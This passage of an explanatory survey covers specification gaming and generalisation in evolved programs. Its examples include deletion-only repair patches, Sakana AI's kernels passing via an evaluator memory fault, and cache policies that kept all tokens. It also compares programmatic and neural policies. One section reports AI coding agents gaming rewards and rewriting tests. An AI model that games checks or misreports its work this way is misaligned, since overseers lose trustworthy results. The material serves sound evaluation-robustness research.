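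A programmer could use those tests for years without noticing the gap, because nobody would submit an empty list as a repair. A search is more likely to find it because it makes so many attempts. If each variant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting a gap, a run of 10,000 independent variants has a 63% chance of producing at least one exploit (1 − 0.9999^10,000).

### A circuit that depended on its chip

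In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the task, which was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a different steady voltage for each. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of the circuit's 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had no clock. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer, so many people thought the task impossible.

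The evaluator loaded each candidate onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. It added up the output voltage over each burst. If i_t is the total for burst t, the score was proportional to

| k₁ · (sum of i_t over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (sum of i_t over the 10 kHz bursts) |

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed between the tones. When the constants k₁ and k₂ were both 1, small measurement effects gave a positive score to circuits that merely copied the input to the output, and the search could not get past them. Thompson adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero, and the resulting values differ by less than 1%.

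After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit separated the tones without visible error. To find which cells it needed, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept each change that didn't worsen its performance. Some cells mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. They must have influenced their neighbours by some other physical route.

The evaluator scored every design on one corner of one chip. It never tested them on another chip or at another temperature, so selection did not favour designs that would work in those conditions. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* suggests that some engineering allowances could make the circuit work across devices and conditions. Thompson did not consider the dependence on physics a fault, because he wanted evolution to use the silicon's natural behaviour. Evolving a portable design would have required scoring each candidate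 on several chips.

### Repairs that delete the feature

Researchers in automatic program repair call a patch plausible if the patched program passes all its tests, and correct only if the program behaves as its developers intended. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) notes that early evaluations mostly counted plausible patches. In 2015, Qi and colleagues checked how many of the patches that three repair systems produced for 105 defects were correct. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) gives their results.

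| System | Defects with a correct patch | Defects with only a plausible but wrong patch | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 2 | 16 | 11% |
| RSRepair | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| AE | 3 | 24 | 11% |

Most of the plausible patches, including all the correct ones, amounted to a single deletion of functionality. The test that exposes a fault usually runs the faulty feature, so deleting the feature makes the failure disappear, and the patch passes if no other test needs it. To illustrate this, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that only deletes code. According to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches* (2019), Kali produced at least as many correct patches as the other three systems.

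Of the three, only GenProg uses evolution. RSRepair tries changes at random and AE works through them systematically, so weak tests can mislead any search that relies on them. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches* also summarises a separate experiment on 998 bugs, which found that overfitted patches often broke functions that the tests barely covered, and that test suites with better coverage led to better patches. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a modern equivalent in code for graphics processors, where a language model can "repair" a fast but faulty program by replacing it with a simpler, slower one that passes the correctness tests.

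Other exploits interfered with files the evaluator relied on. In one project, candidates scored higher the closer their output came to the correct answers, which were stored in text files. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that one candidate deleted these files, after which the evaluator gave perfect scores to it and its peers. The researchers noticed because many perfect solutions appeared at once, and when they read the programs, they found them clearly broken. In another project, which limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

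### Sakana AI's graphics kernels

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Language models first translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its processors. An evolutionary search then tried to make the kernels faster. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the kernel. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times, and some speed-ups were 50 times or more.

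Some of these results were false. An outside tester on Twitter found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) includes the company's apology and mentions an exploit that Sakana AI had caught earlier, in which kernels reused results from a PyTorch run. This can happen if the evaluator runs PyTorch first and leaves the right answer in memory. A kernel that allocates memory for its output but writes nothing to it may receive that same block and pass the comparison.

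The company repaired the evaluator, but some of the benchmark's tasks were also flawed. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a later version of the system on 200 of the tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded more than 80 tasks with design flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times.

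One of the excluded tasks averages several channels into a single number and then applies softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. For a list of one number, the result is always 1, so the evolved kernel used that constant and ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. In another task, PyTorch multiplies an N × N diagonal matrix by an N × M matrix as though the first were full, which takes N²M multiplications. The evolved kernel scaled each row of the second matrix instead, which takes only NM multiplications, and ran 51 times as fast.

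Both kernels give correct answers, and the speed-ups are real. But the speed-ups come from a pointless calculation in the first task and an inefficient baseline in the second, so they provide little evidence about the system's ability to speed up well-written code.

### A cache policy that kept everything

While a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache. The cache can take up as much memory as the model. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens' results to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved such policies with OpenEvolve. They gave each policy a number of tokens to keep and scored it by the model's accuracy on a set of long-text tasks.

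In two of four runs, the best policy scored 95.6 with a budget of 12% of the cache, while the model with its full cache scored 95.7. When Poudel and colleagues checked this suspiciously good result, they found that the policies kept every token.

The cause was that the language model had dropped `[-k:]` from `np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`, the original program's code for selecting the k highest-scoring tokens. `np.argpartition` reorders the tokens' positions so that the k best come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those. With scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7 and k = 2, the original code returns the positions of the second and fourth tokens. Without `[-k:]`, the policy returned all four. The evaluator accepted this because it did not check the length of the output.

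With the missing code restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, far below the 84.6 of the best policy that Poudel and colleagues found. The low scores make sense because once a policy keeps every token, its ranking of them no longer affects its score, so selection no longer removes bad rankings.

In a longer run, the same exploit displaced a real result. After 1,073 rounds, the search had found a policy that scored 90.7, close to the researchers' best under the same conditions. At round 1,264, a policy that kept every token scored 95.6 and became the new best, and the search did not retain the earlier policy. This time the language model had edited a function outside the markers meant to limit its changes. OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers, and its standard prompt did not mention them.

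### Defences and their costs

The main defences, from weakest to strongest, are assertions, held-out tests, code review, restrictions on the evolved part and formal proof. The order is only rough, because a weaker defence can catch an exploit that a stronger one misses.

An assertion is a line of code that reports an error when a stated condition is false. After the first exploit, Poudel and colleagues used assertions to require each policy of this type to return exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the prompt. The evaluator now rejects any policy that breaks these rules, so that policy can't become a parent. Assertions take almost no computation, but someone has to list every requirement, including those that seem too obvious to mention, and an assertion can't enforce a requirement that nobody thought of.

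Held-out tests catch programs that fit only the cases used in the search, such as the contest programs that Pelleriti and colleagues found scoring higher on public tests but lower on private ones. A patch from Kali fails when a new test uses the deleted feature. Several repair tools generate new test inputs automatically, although someone still has to know the correct outputs. Held-out tests take extra evaluation time and need data that the search never sees. They also miss any exploit that works equally well on new cases. The cache policies were evolved on a small part of the benchmark and still scored 95.6 on all of it, because keeping every token helps with any text.

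*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a second language-model agent reads a program's code after the evaluator scores it and rejects the program if it seems to exploit the scoring. The test task was to place 26 circles in a 1-by-1 square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Each setting had two runs with equal budgets of tokens, the text that the models read and write. GPT-5.1-codex-mini, the weaker of the two models that wrote programs, also did all the reviewing.

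| Model that wrote the programs | Review | Average programs per run | Rejected as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

In runs where the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts, the reviewer rejected 16.6% of the stronger model's programs and again none of the weaker model's.

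Without review, the stronger model produced programs that scored more than 10 billion, which is impossible. The circles don't overlap, so their areas add up to at most 1 and the squares of their radii to at most 1/π. The radii of 26 circles can then add up to at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues removed scores above 3 from the unreviewed runs, and the best remaining score was the same as with review. They conclude that review helped the stronger model, but in their own results the reviewed runs tied with the unreviewed ones without the database and scored slightly lower with it (2.63110 against 2.63599). A one-line assertion would have worked as well on this task, though it would miss an exploit with a believable score, such as 2.64, which a reviewer might catch.

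Review used enough of the budget to reduce the stronger model's output by about a quarter. Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewer was wrong, so the 0% for the weaker model could include missed exploits, though that model's unreviewed runs contained no impossible scores either. Lange and colleagues give some idea of how reliable such reviewers are. They tuned three of them to spot kernels with compilation, memory or numerical errors, using 30 kernels for each, half of them faulty. The reviewers were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

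Restricting what the evolved code can affect makes some exploits impossible. If the evolved part of a sorting program could only choose which two items to swap next, the program could not lose any items. FunSearch's fixed skeleton works this way, as does Google's scheduler, where the evolved function only ranks machines that have room for the job. However, the search then can't find solutions that need changes elsewhere. A restricted program can also still be bad at its task, like the corrected cache policy that scored 27.0. Software also has to enforce the restriction. Poudel and colleagues estimate that about ten lines of code would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the markers.

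A formal proof of equivalence shows that two programs give the same output for every permitted input. For small functions, ordinary algebra may be enough, as it is for the two ways of writing the last terms of the scheduling formula. A computer can also check every case if there are few enough. A circuit with 20 binary inputs has 1,048,576 combinations, but a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many to check, so a proof requires reasoning about the code. This can take expert work, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Rounding also makes proofs harder, because two formulas that are equal in algebra can give slightly different results on a computer.

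Even a valid proof of equivalence only shows that the new program matches the old one, including its faults. The kernel that replaced softmax with a constant is equivalent to the PyTorch code for ordinary inputs, so a proof would have succeeded. Many evolved programs also have no existing program to match. A new cache policy is supposed to behave differently from existing ones, so people can only prove that it has particular properties, such as always producing output of the right length.

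### Trained networks and hand-written code

Training by gradient descent has the same weakness, because it also improves a score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the gap between what developers want, r*, and what they measure, r̃, as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where x is the input and y the output. In these terms, an exploit is an output with a high r̃ and a low r*. Wang and colleagues survey many examples in language models, from answers padded out because the scoring favours length to coding agents that rewrite the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) observed explicit reward hacking by two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

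An exploit can spread further from a trained network than from an evolved program. Deleting an evolved program removes its exploit, but a trained network may be used for many tasks, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to exploit other evaluators. Language-model-driven evolution has some of this risk too, since a model that has learned to exploit evaluators could write exploits into every program it evolves.

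Someone who writes a program by hand knows what it is for, including requirements that no test covers. That knowledge rules out absurd solutions, such as a sorting program that returns an empty list, but not ordinary mistakes. Repair systems such as GenProg exist because people write faulty code. Evaluators are usually hand-written too, so someone who chooses an evolved program because they don't trust their own code still has to trust the evaluator they wrote. People wrote the sorting tests that accepted an empty list and the cache evaluator that did not check the length of the output.

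### Whether exploits are easier to find in code

In several of these cases, people first noticed the exploit without reading any code. Poudel and colleagues noticed a score that was too high, and the researchers whose answer files disappeared noticed that many perfect solutions had suddenly appeared. The same warning signs would appear with a trained network.

The advantage of code was clearer once people knew that something was wrong. Poudel and colleagues traced the fault to one missing expression, restored it and measured how well the policies actually performed. With a network, they would probably have had to correct the evaluator and train again. A repair that deletes a feature is also easy to spot in the list of changed lines.

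Reading the code can also reveal exploits when the score isn't suspicious. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed kernels from Sakana AI's published archive without running them, starting with the fastest for each of 59 problems and moving to the next whenever the review classified one as gaming the benchmark. But reviewers can miss exploits. Sakana AI had checked its top kernels for exploitative code before an outsider found the memory exploit. The softmax kernel contains a long and convincing calculation of the averages, then ignores the result. A comment in the code explains that the softmax of a single value is always 1, but someone who checked only that the expected steps were present would have approved the kernel.

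Thompson's circuit is the strongest counterexample. Its full wiring diagram was available, but anyone relying on the diagram would have discarded cells that the circuit needed. Conversely, some networks are small enough to analyse. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes evolved networks that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. The networks had almost no connections, and the researchers worked out that they ignored the food. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its last reward.

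None of these cases compares the same exploit in code and in a network of similar size. They support the limited claim that exploits are easier to explain and repair in code than in a network once somebody suspects them. The evidence that they are easier to notice in code is much weaker.

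## Testing all three kinds of system on unseen cases

An evolved program can be free of exploits and still work only on the cases that guided the search. It may apply the wrong rule to inputs those cases didn't include, and assertions and code review may not reveal the error. Running the program on held-out cases tests for this directly, and the same test works for hand-written code and trained networks.

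### Setting up a fair comparison

To compare a hand-written scheduling rule, an evolved one and a trained network, an engineer should give all three the same inputs and objective. Evolution and training should get the same amount of computation, and the engineer should repeat each from several random starting points, called seeds, because a single run may be lucky or unlucky. Some of the unseen cases should resemble the training cases, and others should differ systematically, for example by having more machines or a heavier load.

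Published comparisons seldom meet these conditions. *Learn to optimise for job shop scheduling* (Xu et al., 2025) surveys work on the standard problem of deciding which machine in a factory should do each step of each job, and in what order. Studies of genetic programming typically simulate factories where 3,000 or 6,000 jobs arrive over time, while studies of reinforcement learning typically use at most a few hundred jobs, all known in advance. Genetic programming also usually scores a rule by the final objective, such as total lateness, while reinforcement learning scores each decision with a reward that someone has to design. A high total reward does not guarantee little lateness.

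Budgets for language-model-driven evolution and neural network training are hard to equalise because no single unit suits both. Most of the money spent on this kind of evolution goes on calls to the language model, whereas training a network in a simulator mainly takes computing time. Two searches that use the same number of simulated steps can therefore differ greatly in cost.

Picking the best of several runs can also mislead. Suppose ten policies each have a true success rate of 60%, and the engineer tests each on ten cases. There is an 84% chance that at least one will succeed eight times or more. The engineer should test the winner again on fresh cases before quoting its success rate.

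### Evolved programs that pass every training case

*Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, 2017) tested about 900 programs that PushGP had evolved for 24 of the introductory exercises in PSB1. Every program passed all its training cases, but only 65% also passed all the unseen ones.

The rate varied widely between exercises. None of the 14 programs for Super Anagrams passed the unseen cases. The average is weighted towards easy exercises, because more than half of the programs came from five exercises on which at least 80% of runs had passed the training cases.

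Suppose a program is meant to return the smaller of two numbers. It finds the smaller number correctly, but an unnecessary instruction then replaces any result above 90 with 90. If no training case has both numbers above 90, the program passes them all but fails on unseen cases where both are. Deleting the instruction would change none of the training answers and would make the program correct for all inputs.

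Helmuth and colleagues automated this kind of deletion. Their procedure removes a few random pieces of a program and reruns the training cases. It keeps the shorter version if the errors are exactly the same and otherwise restores the pieces. They repeated this step 10,000 times per program, which takes as many evaluations as ten generations of a search with 1,000 programs. On most exercises, the programs shrank to half their size or less.

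After shortening, 76% passed the unseen cases. About a third of the shortened versions of programs that had failed now passed, while just over 1% of the shortened versions of programs that had passed now failed. Shortening can cause such failures because removing code needed only for unseen inputs, like removing useless code, doesn't change the results on the training cases. One correct program for an exercise called Double Letters was especially vulnerable. With one version of the procedure, only 37 of its 100 shortened forms still passed the unseen cases.

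Shortening was most likely to repair programs that ended up very short, while those that stayed long usually kept failing. This may be partly because easy exercises may have solutions that are short and generalise readily. Differences between exercises don't explain the rise from 65% to 76%, because it compares the same programs before and after shortening.

*Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) reports a similar pattern for another system that searches for programs. Averaged over 18 problems, 79.9% of the programs that passed their training cases also passed the unseen ones. The figure was 84.3% for the final, simplified program of each successful run, and 100% for runs that reached the smallest size found. A user can therefore run the search many times and keep the shortest program. This requires much more computation but no extra test cases.

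Language models don't remove the problem. In the contest programs that Pelleriti and colleagues rescored, higher public scores often came with lower private ones.

### Racing, grids and parking

Several studies have reported that programmatic policies generalise better than neural ones. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined four of these studies in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* to check whether the comparisons were fair to the neural networks.

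In 2018, Abhinav Verma and colleagues introduced NDPS, which first trains a network to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and then searches for a short program that imitates the network. The programs switch between standard control formulas, which respond to a sensor's current error, its accumulated error and its latest change. On new tracks, the programs finished but the networks crashed. But the networks were faster on the training tracks, so Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs handled sharper turns because they drove more slowly.

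To test this, they changed the reward for the networks, which was

reward = β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre line. The original studies used β = 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues used β = 0.5. When the car points straight along the track, the reward simplifies to V·(β − |d|), so driving faster pays only while |d| is less than β. Halving β halves the distance from the centre at which extra speed still pays.

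| Track | Programs, lap time | Networks, original reward | Networks, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76% succeeded) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69% succeeded) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (all succeeded) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (all succeeded) |

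The networks trained on G-Track-1 were tested on the next two tracks, and those trained on Aalborg on the last two. The percentages cover only the networks that learned to complete their training track, 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. If the rest are counted as failures, about a third of the networks trained on G-Track-1 could drive G-Track-2. An engineer would notice before deployment that a network could not complete its training track, but would have to train more networks to get a good one.

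The result shows that networks can generalise on these tracks. It is weaker evidence that speed explains the whole difference, because Rajabpour and colleagues took the figures for the programs and the original reward from the 2018 experiments, and other training details may have differed. They also conjecture that faster programs would crash on the new tracks, but they didn't test this.

KAREL is a set of tasks for a simulated robot on a grid. In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues introduced LEAPS, which searches for programs that control the robot. These programs can check only the robot's immediate surroundings, such as whether the cell ahead is clear, while one of the neural networks in the original comparison received the whole grid. LEAPS and this network were both trained on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and then tested on grids of 100 × 100.

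Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simple network on the same local information as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The network needs the last action because the robot may sense the same surroundings in different situations, such as going up and going down a staircase. The table gives average scores on the large grids, out of a perfect 1.00.

| System | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
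|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS programs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network with the whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network with local information and a learned memory | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Simple network with local information and the last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The simple network matched the programs on two tasks and clearly beat them on two more. With local information, the change in grid size matters much less, because the cells next to the robot look alike on small and large grids. In a maze, the robot can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works at any size. On Harvester, the simple network scored only 0.59 even on the small grid, so it was already failing before the grid changed.

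This comparison was also somewhat unequal. Rajabpour and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings for their network and used the best, but took the LEAPS results from the original study.

In the PARKING task, a car must pull out of a space between two parked cars. The parked cars are 12.0 to 13.5 units apart in training and only 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. The programs come from a method that Inala and colleagues published in 2020. Each program consists of a few modes, such as "forwards and left", and conditions for switching between them. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 programs and 15 networks and tested each from 100 starting positions.

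The programs' average success rate fell from 0.26 in training to 0.16 in the test, and the networks' fell from 0.86 to 0.18. The programs lost much less of their performance, but the networks still did slightly better in the test. Someone who needs a policy that always works would care more about how many succeeded from all 100 test positions, which was two of the 30 programs and none of the 15 networks. That difference could easily be chance. If each network had the programs' 1 in 15 chance of succeeding from every position, there would be a 36% chance that none of the 15 did.

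### Evolved policies against trained networks

None of the programs in those three tasks were evolved. NDPS lists candidate programs by brute force and refines them, LEAPS searches the internal space of a trained network for a point that decodes into a program, and the parking method fits its programs to imitate worked-out manoeuvres. The results are therefore evidence about how code compares with network weights, but they reveal little about evolution. To separate the effect of using code from the effect of evolution, an experimenter would also need networks found without gradients.

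Rajabpour and colleagues did use evolution for a fourth task, SPARSEMAZE, which they designed to favour programs. Its mazes have wide corridors, so following a wall isn't enough, and finding the shortest path requires keeping track of the cells already examined. They ran FunSearch with Qwen 2.5-Coder, an openly available language model. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that examines cells in order of their distance from the start. The algorithm stores the cells to examine next in a queue, a first-in, first-out list.

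The evolved program scored 1.00 on both the 20 × 20 training mazes and the 100 × 100 test mazes. Networks with a learned memory scored 0.09 and 0.11 respectively. These networks failed to learn the task even on the training mazes, so we can infer almost nothing from their scores about how well a successful network would generalise.

The comparison also uses only one run of FunSearch, against 30 trained networks. As Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge, breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. The published program can make these jumps in memory because it reads the full map of walls and the goal's position, and plans a route before moving. The networks apparently received only local information. In KAREL, the programs lost their advantage when the inputs were made equal. Here the inputs were unequal again, this time in the program's favour.

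Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, compared evolved code with a trained network on LunarLander, a standard task in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The policy receives eight numbers, such as position, speed and angle, and chooses one of four actions. GPT-4o wrote the variants of the code. The most successful of three evolutionary methods also gave GPT-4o statistics on each policy's attempts and descriptions of how they failed.

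The best evolved policy was 59 lines long and succeeded in 70% of its attempts, compared with 60% for a network of about 10,000 weights. An attempt counted as a success if its total reward was at least 200. The network's average reward was much higher, at 214 compared with 144. Guo and colleagues explain that the evolved code tends either to land well or to fail badly, while the network is more consistent.

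The difference of ten percentage points is too small to show which is more reliable. Guo and colleagues scored policies on ten attempts each during the search, and if the final figures also come from ten attempts, the difference is one landing. They gave no spread for the 70%. A shorter search, averaged over five seeds, reached only 40%. The long search and the network's training each used about a million simulated steps, which is a fair match, but the search also needed about 200 calls to the language model. Guo and colleagues did not test a hand-written controller or vary the landing conditions, for example by adding wind.

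### One scheduling task for all three systems

*GPRL on Learning Heuristics for Dynamic Scheduling* (2024) compares all three kinds of system on factory scheduling. Jobs arrive over time at three work centres with two machines each. A routing rule picks the machine for each step of a job, and a sequencing rule picks which waiting job a free machine takes next. The study combined four hand-written rules of each type into 16 pairs. It also evolved pairs of rules with genetic programming and trained pairs of neural networks with reinforcement learning, running each method 30 times.

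The evolved rules and the networks used the same features and learned from the same 100 simulated factories. The table shows total lateness on 100 unseen factories of the same kind, where lower is better. For the hand-written rules, each row shows the result of whichever pair did best, which favors them because nobody would know in advance which pair to choose.

| Processing times and due dates | Best hand-written pair | Trained networks | Evolved rules |
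|---|---|---|---|
| Varied times, tight dates | 1,211 | 1,171 | 963 |
| Varied times, looser dates | 585 | 617 | 389 |
| Similar times, tight dates | 2,230 | 2,134 | 1,857 |
| Similar times, looser dates | 1,102 | 1,089 | 770 |

The researchers then tested the same rules and networks, without retraining, on 16 harder sets of factories with more jobs or more work centres. The evolved rules had the best average result on all 16 sets. The networks beat the best hand-written pair on 11.

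Evolution was less predictable, though. In the first row, the standard deviation between runs was 179 for the evolved rules and 37 for the networks. A single search may produce a rule much worse than average, so it makes sense to evolve several and choose between them on separate test cases.

The conditions also favoured evolution in several ways. The search ran 5,000 simulations, trying 50 candidates on each of the 100 training factories, while the networks went through those factories far fewer times. The evolved rules were scored directly on lateness, and the networks on a hand-designed reward. The two rules in each evolved pair developed together, but each network learned alongside a simple fixed rule in place of its partner. The sequencing network could choose only among four hand-written rules, whereas evolution could create new ones.

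More training alone would probably not have closed the gap, because doubling the number of training factories from 100 to 200 hardly changed the networks' results. The reward and the restricted choice of jobs are more likely causes. The study therefore supports this form of genetic programming over this particular network design, but it does not show how a network with a better reward and free choice of jobs would perform.

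### Evolved rules on changed instances

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of the Generalisation Ability of Genetic Programming-evolved Scheduling Rules*, looked for the point at which evolved factory rules stop working. They evolved rules for one type of factory, tested them on others and repeated each experiment 30 times. The score was the average weighted lateness,

(1/n) · Σ w · max(0, C − d)

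where n is the number of jobs, w a job's importance, C its completion time and d its due date. A job that finishes early counts as zero. The table shows what happened when only the number of machines changed.

| Machines in the test | Evolved on 2 | Evolved on 5 | Evolved on 10 | Evolved on 20 | Evolved on 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 639 | 654 | 690 | 743 | 1,003 |
| 50 | 1,036 | 219 | 73 | 65 | 61 |

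Rules evolved on two machines were about 17 times worse on 50 machines than rules evolved on 50. Keeping the ratio of jobs to machines constant didn't prevent this kind of failure. The earlier study's rules had held up in larger factories, but each work centre there still had two machines, so a routing decision was a choice between two. In the factories of Zhu and colleagues, a step could have up to 50 possible machines, and such a choice never came up when rules were evolved with at most two.

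Adding jobs had a different effect. On factories with 100 jobs, rules evolved on 5,000 jobs scored 280, while rules evolved on 100 jobs scored 298 (lower is better). The larger factories produced similar decisions but far more of them, about 31,000 compared with 747. When the type of decision stays the same, more training data can help more than training on factories of the same size as the test cases.

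Zhu and colleagues also found a way to estimate the risk in advance. They ran a fixed rule in each type of factory, recorded the workload of a machine at each decision and measured how far the distributions overlapped. Factories running at 50% and 99% of capacity had an overlap of only 0.09. Across five levels of capacity use, performance was worse when the overlap was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.91. Each correlation is based on only five points, but the check takes little computation and doesn't require running the evolved rule.

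An average score can hide a few severe failures. Rules evolved on factory data generated from a normal distribution averaged 110 (lower is better) when tested on data from an exponential distribution, compared with 15 for rules evolved on exponential data. The standard deviation of the first group's scores was 501, so a few of its 30 rules must have failed completely while most did far better than the average.

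Language-model-driven evolution has the same weakness. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared five evolved bin-packing rules, three from FunSearch and two from a related system, with five hand-written ones on 6,064 problems from 12 sources. They scored each rule by the percentage of bins it used above a theoretical minimum. Best fit, a hand-written rule that dates from the 1970s at the latest, did best overall.

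The contrast was sharpest for a rule called FSW, which FunSearch had evolved on items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a common model of real workloads. On such problems with 10,000 items, FSW used 0.37% more bins than the minimum, compared with 4.00% for best fit. Across the 12 sources, FSW used 113% more bins than the minimum, compared with 5.85% for best fit. FSW came last on every source, including a Weibull distribution with different parameters.

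A possible reason for the failure is that FSW's choice of bin can depend on the units of measurement. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, its code adds the terms (b − M)²/s, b²/s² and b²/s³, where M is the largest free space in any bin. Measuring everything in units half as large doubles all the sizes but leaves the packing problem the same, and best fit still picks the same bin. In FSW, the first term doubles, the second stays the same and the third halves, so the rule may pick a different bin. Sim and colleagues did not test whether this caused the failure.

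Another FunSearch rule, FS1, came second overall. It gives each bin a fixed score based on how much space the item would leave, with the highest scores for gaps of a few units. In problems with much larger sizes, almost every gap falls into the last category, so almost all bins get the same score. If ties go to the earliest bin, FS1 then behaves like first fit, a hand-written rule that puts an item in the first bin with room. This similarity may partly explain its good results on unfamiliar problems.

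Sim and colleagues also tuned the constants of the evolved rules, which changed the average results by no more than 2.5%. They suggest that no amount of tuning could fix rules this specialised, but their experiment doesn't show that, because they tuned each rule on the kind of problem it had been evolved for. Tuning on a mixture of the 12 sources would test the claim.

Knowing why the evolved rules win where they do would also help. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) found 91 papers that cite FunSearch and mention bin packing, but identified none that had examined why FunSearch's rules beat the standard ones. Without an explanation, an engineer can only test a rule on each new type of problem.

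### Whether a rule has to generalise

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) regard specialisation as an advantage. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, they argue that no single rule suits every workload and that engineers should evolve a new one for each. A cache keeps copies of recently used data, and their system, PolicySmith, evolves rules for choosing what to discard when the cache is full. They evolved eight rules, each on one recording of real requests, and compared them with 14 established policies.

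Each evolved rule matched or beat all 14 established policies on the recording it was evolved on, but results varied on the other recordings in the same collection. Of the four rules evolved from a collection of 105 recordings, the best beat every established policy on 48% of the recordings and the worst on 14%. In a second collection, which had 14 recordings, the range was 21% to 64%. The policy with the best average in both collections was GDSF, which a researcher at Hewlett-Packard wrote in 1998.

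Dwivedula and colleagues conclude that their rules don't overfit to a single recording, which is reasonable for the best rules but not for all eight. The test recordings also came from the same collections as the training ones, so evolving a rule on one collection and trying it on the other would be a stricter test.

Whether specialisation is worthwhile depends partly on how much money and computation it takes. The language model cost about $7 in total for the eight searches, and evaluating the candidates in one of them took 5.5 hours of processor time. At that price an engineer can easily run a new search when the workload changes. Sim and colleagues, who were more sceptical, cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for a FunSearch experiment. Even if a new search is inexpensive, the engineer has to notice that the workload has changed. If the change goes unnoticed, the old rule stays in use,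 and a general rule such as best fit or GDSF is the safer choice.

### Tasks that begin with raw data

In all these tasks, a person had already turned the problem into a few meaningful quantities. The racing programs had 29 sensor readings, the lander had eight numbers and the scheduling rules had 15 features. By contrast, a small greyscale photograph of 100 × 100 pixels contains 10,000 numbers, and a single pixel reveals almost nothing about what the photograph shows. Nobody knows how to write short rules that recognise a pedestrian from pixels, and none of these studies tried to evolve any.

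For recognising images or speech, a trained network is the obvious choice. Evolved code can still use a network's output, for example by choosing how to brake once a network has located a pedestrian. The system then depends on both parts, and testing the code on perfect measurements doesn't show how the code behaves when the network is wrong.

Networks can also do better when a task benefits from fine adjustment. On the racing tracks used for training, the networks trained with the original reward were faster than the programs, by 7 seconds on G-Track-1 and 49 seconds on Aalborg.

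### Why programs sometimes generalise better

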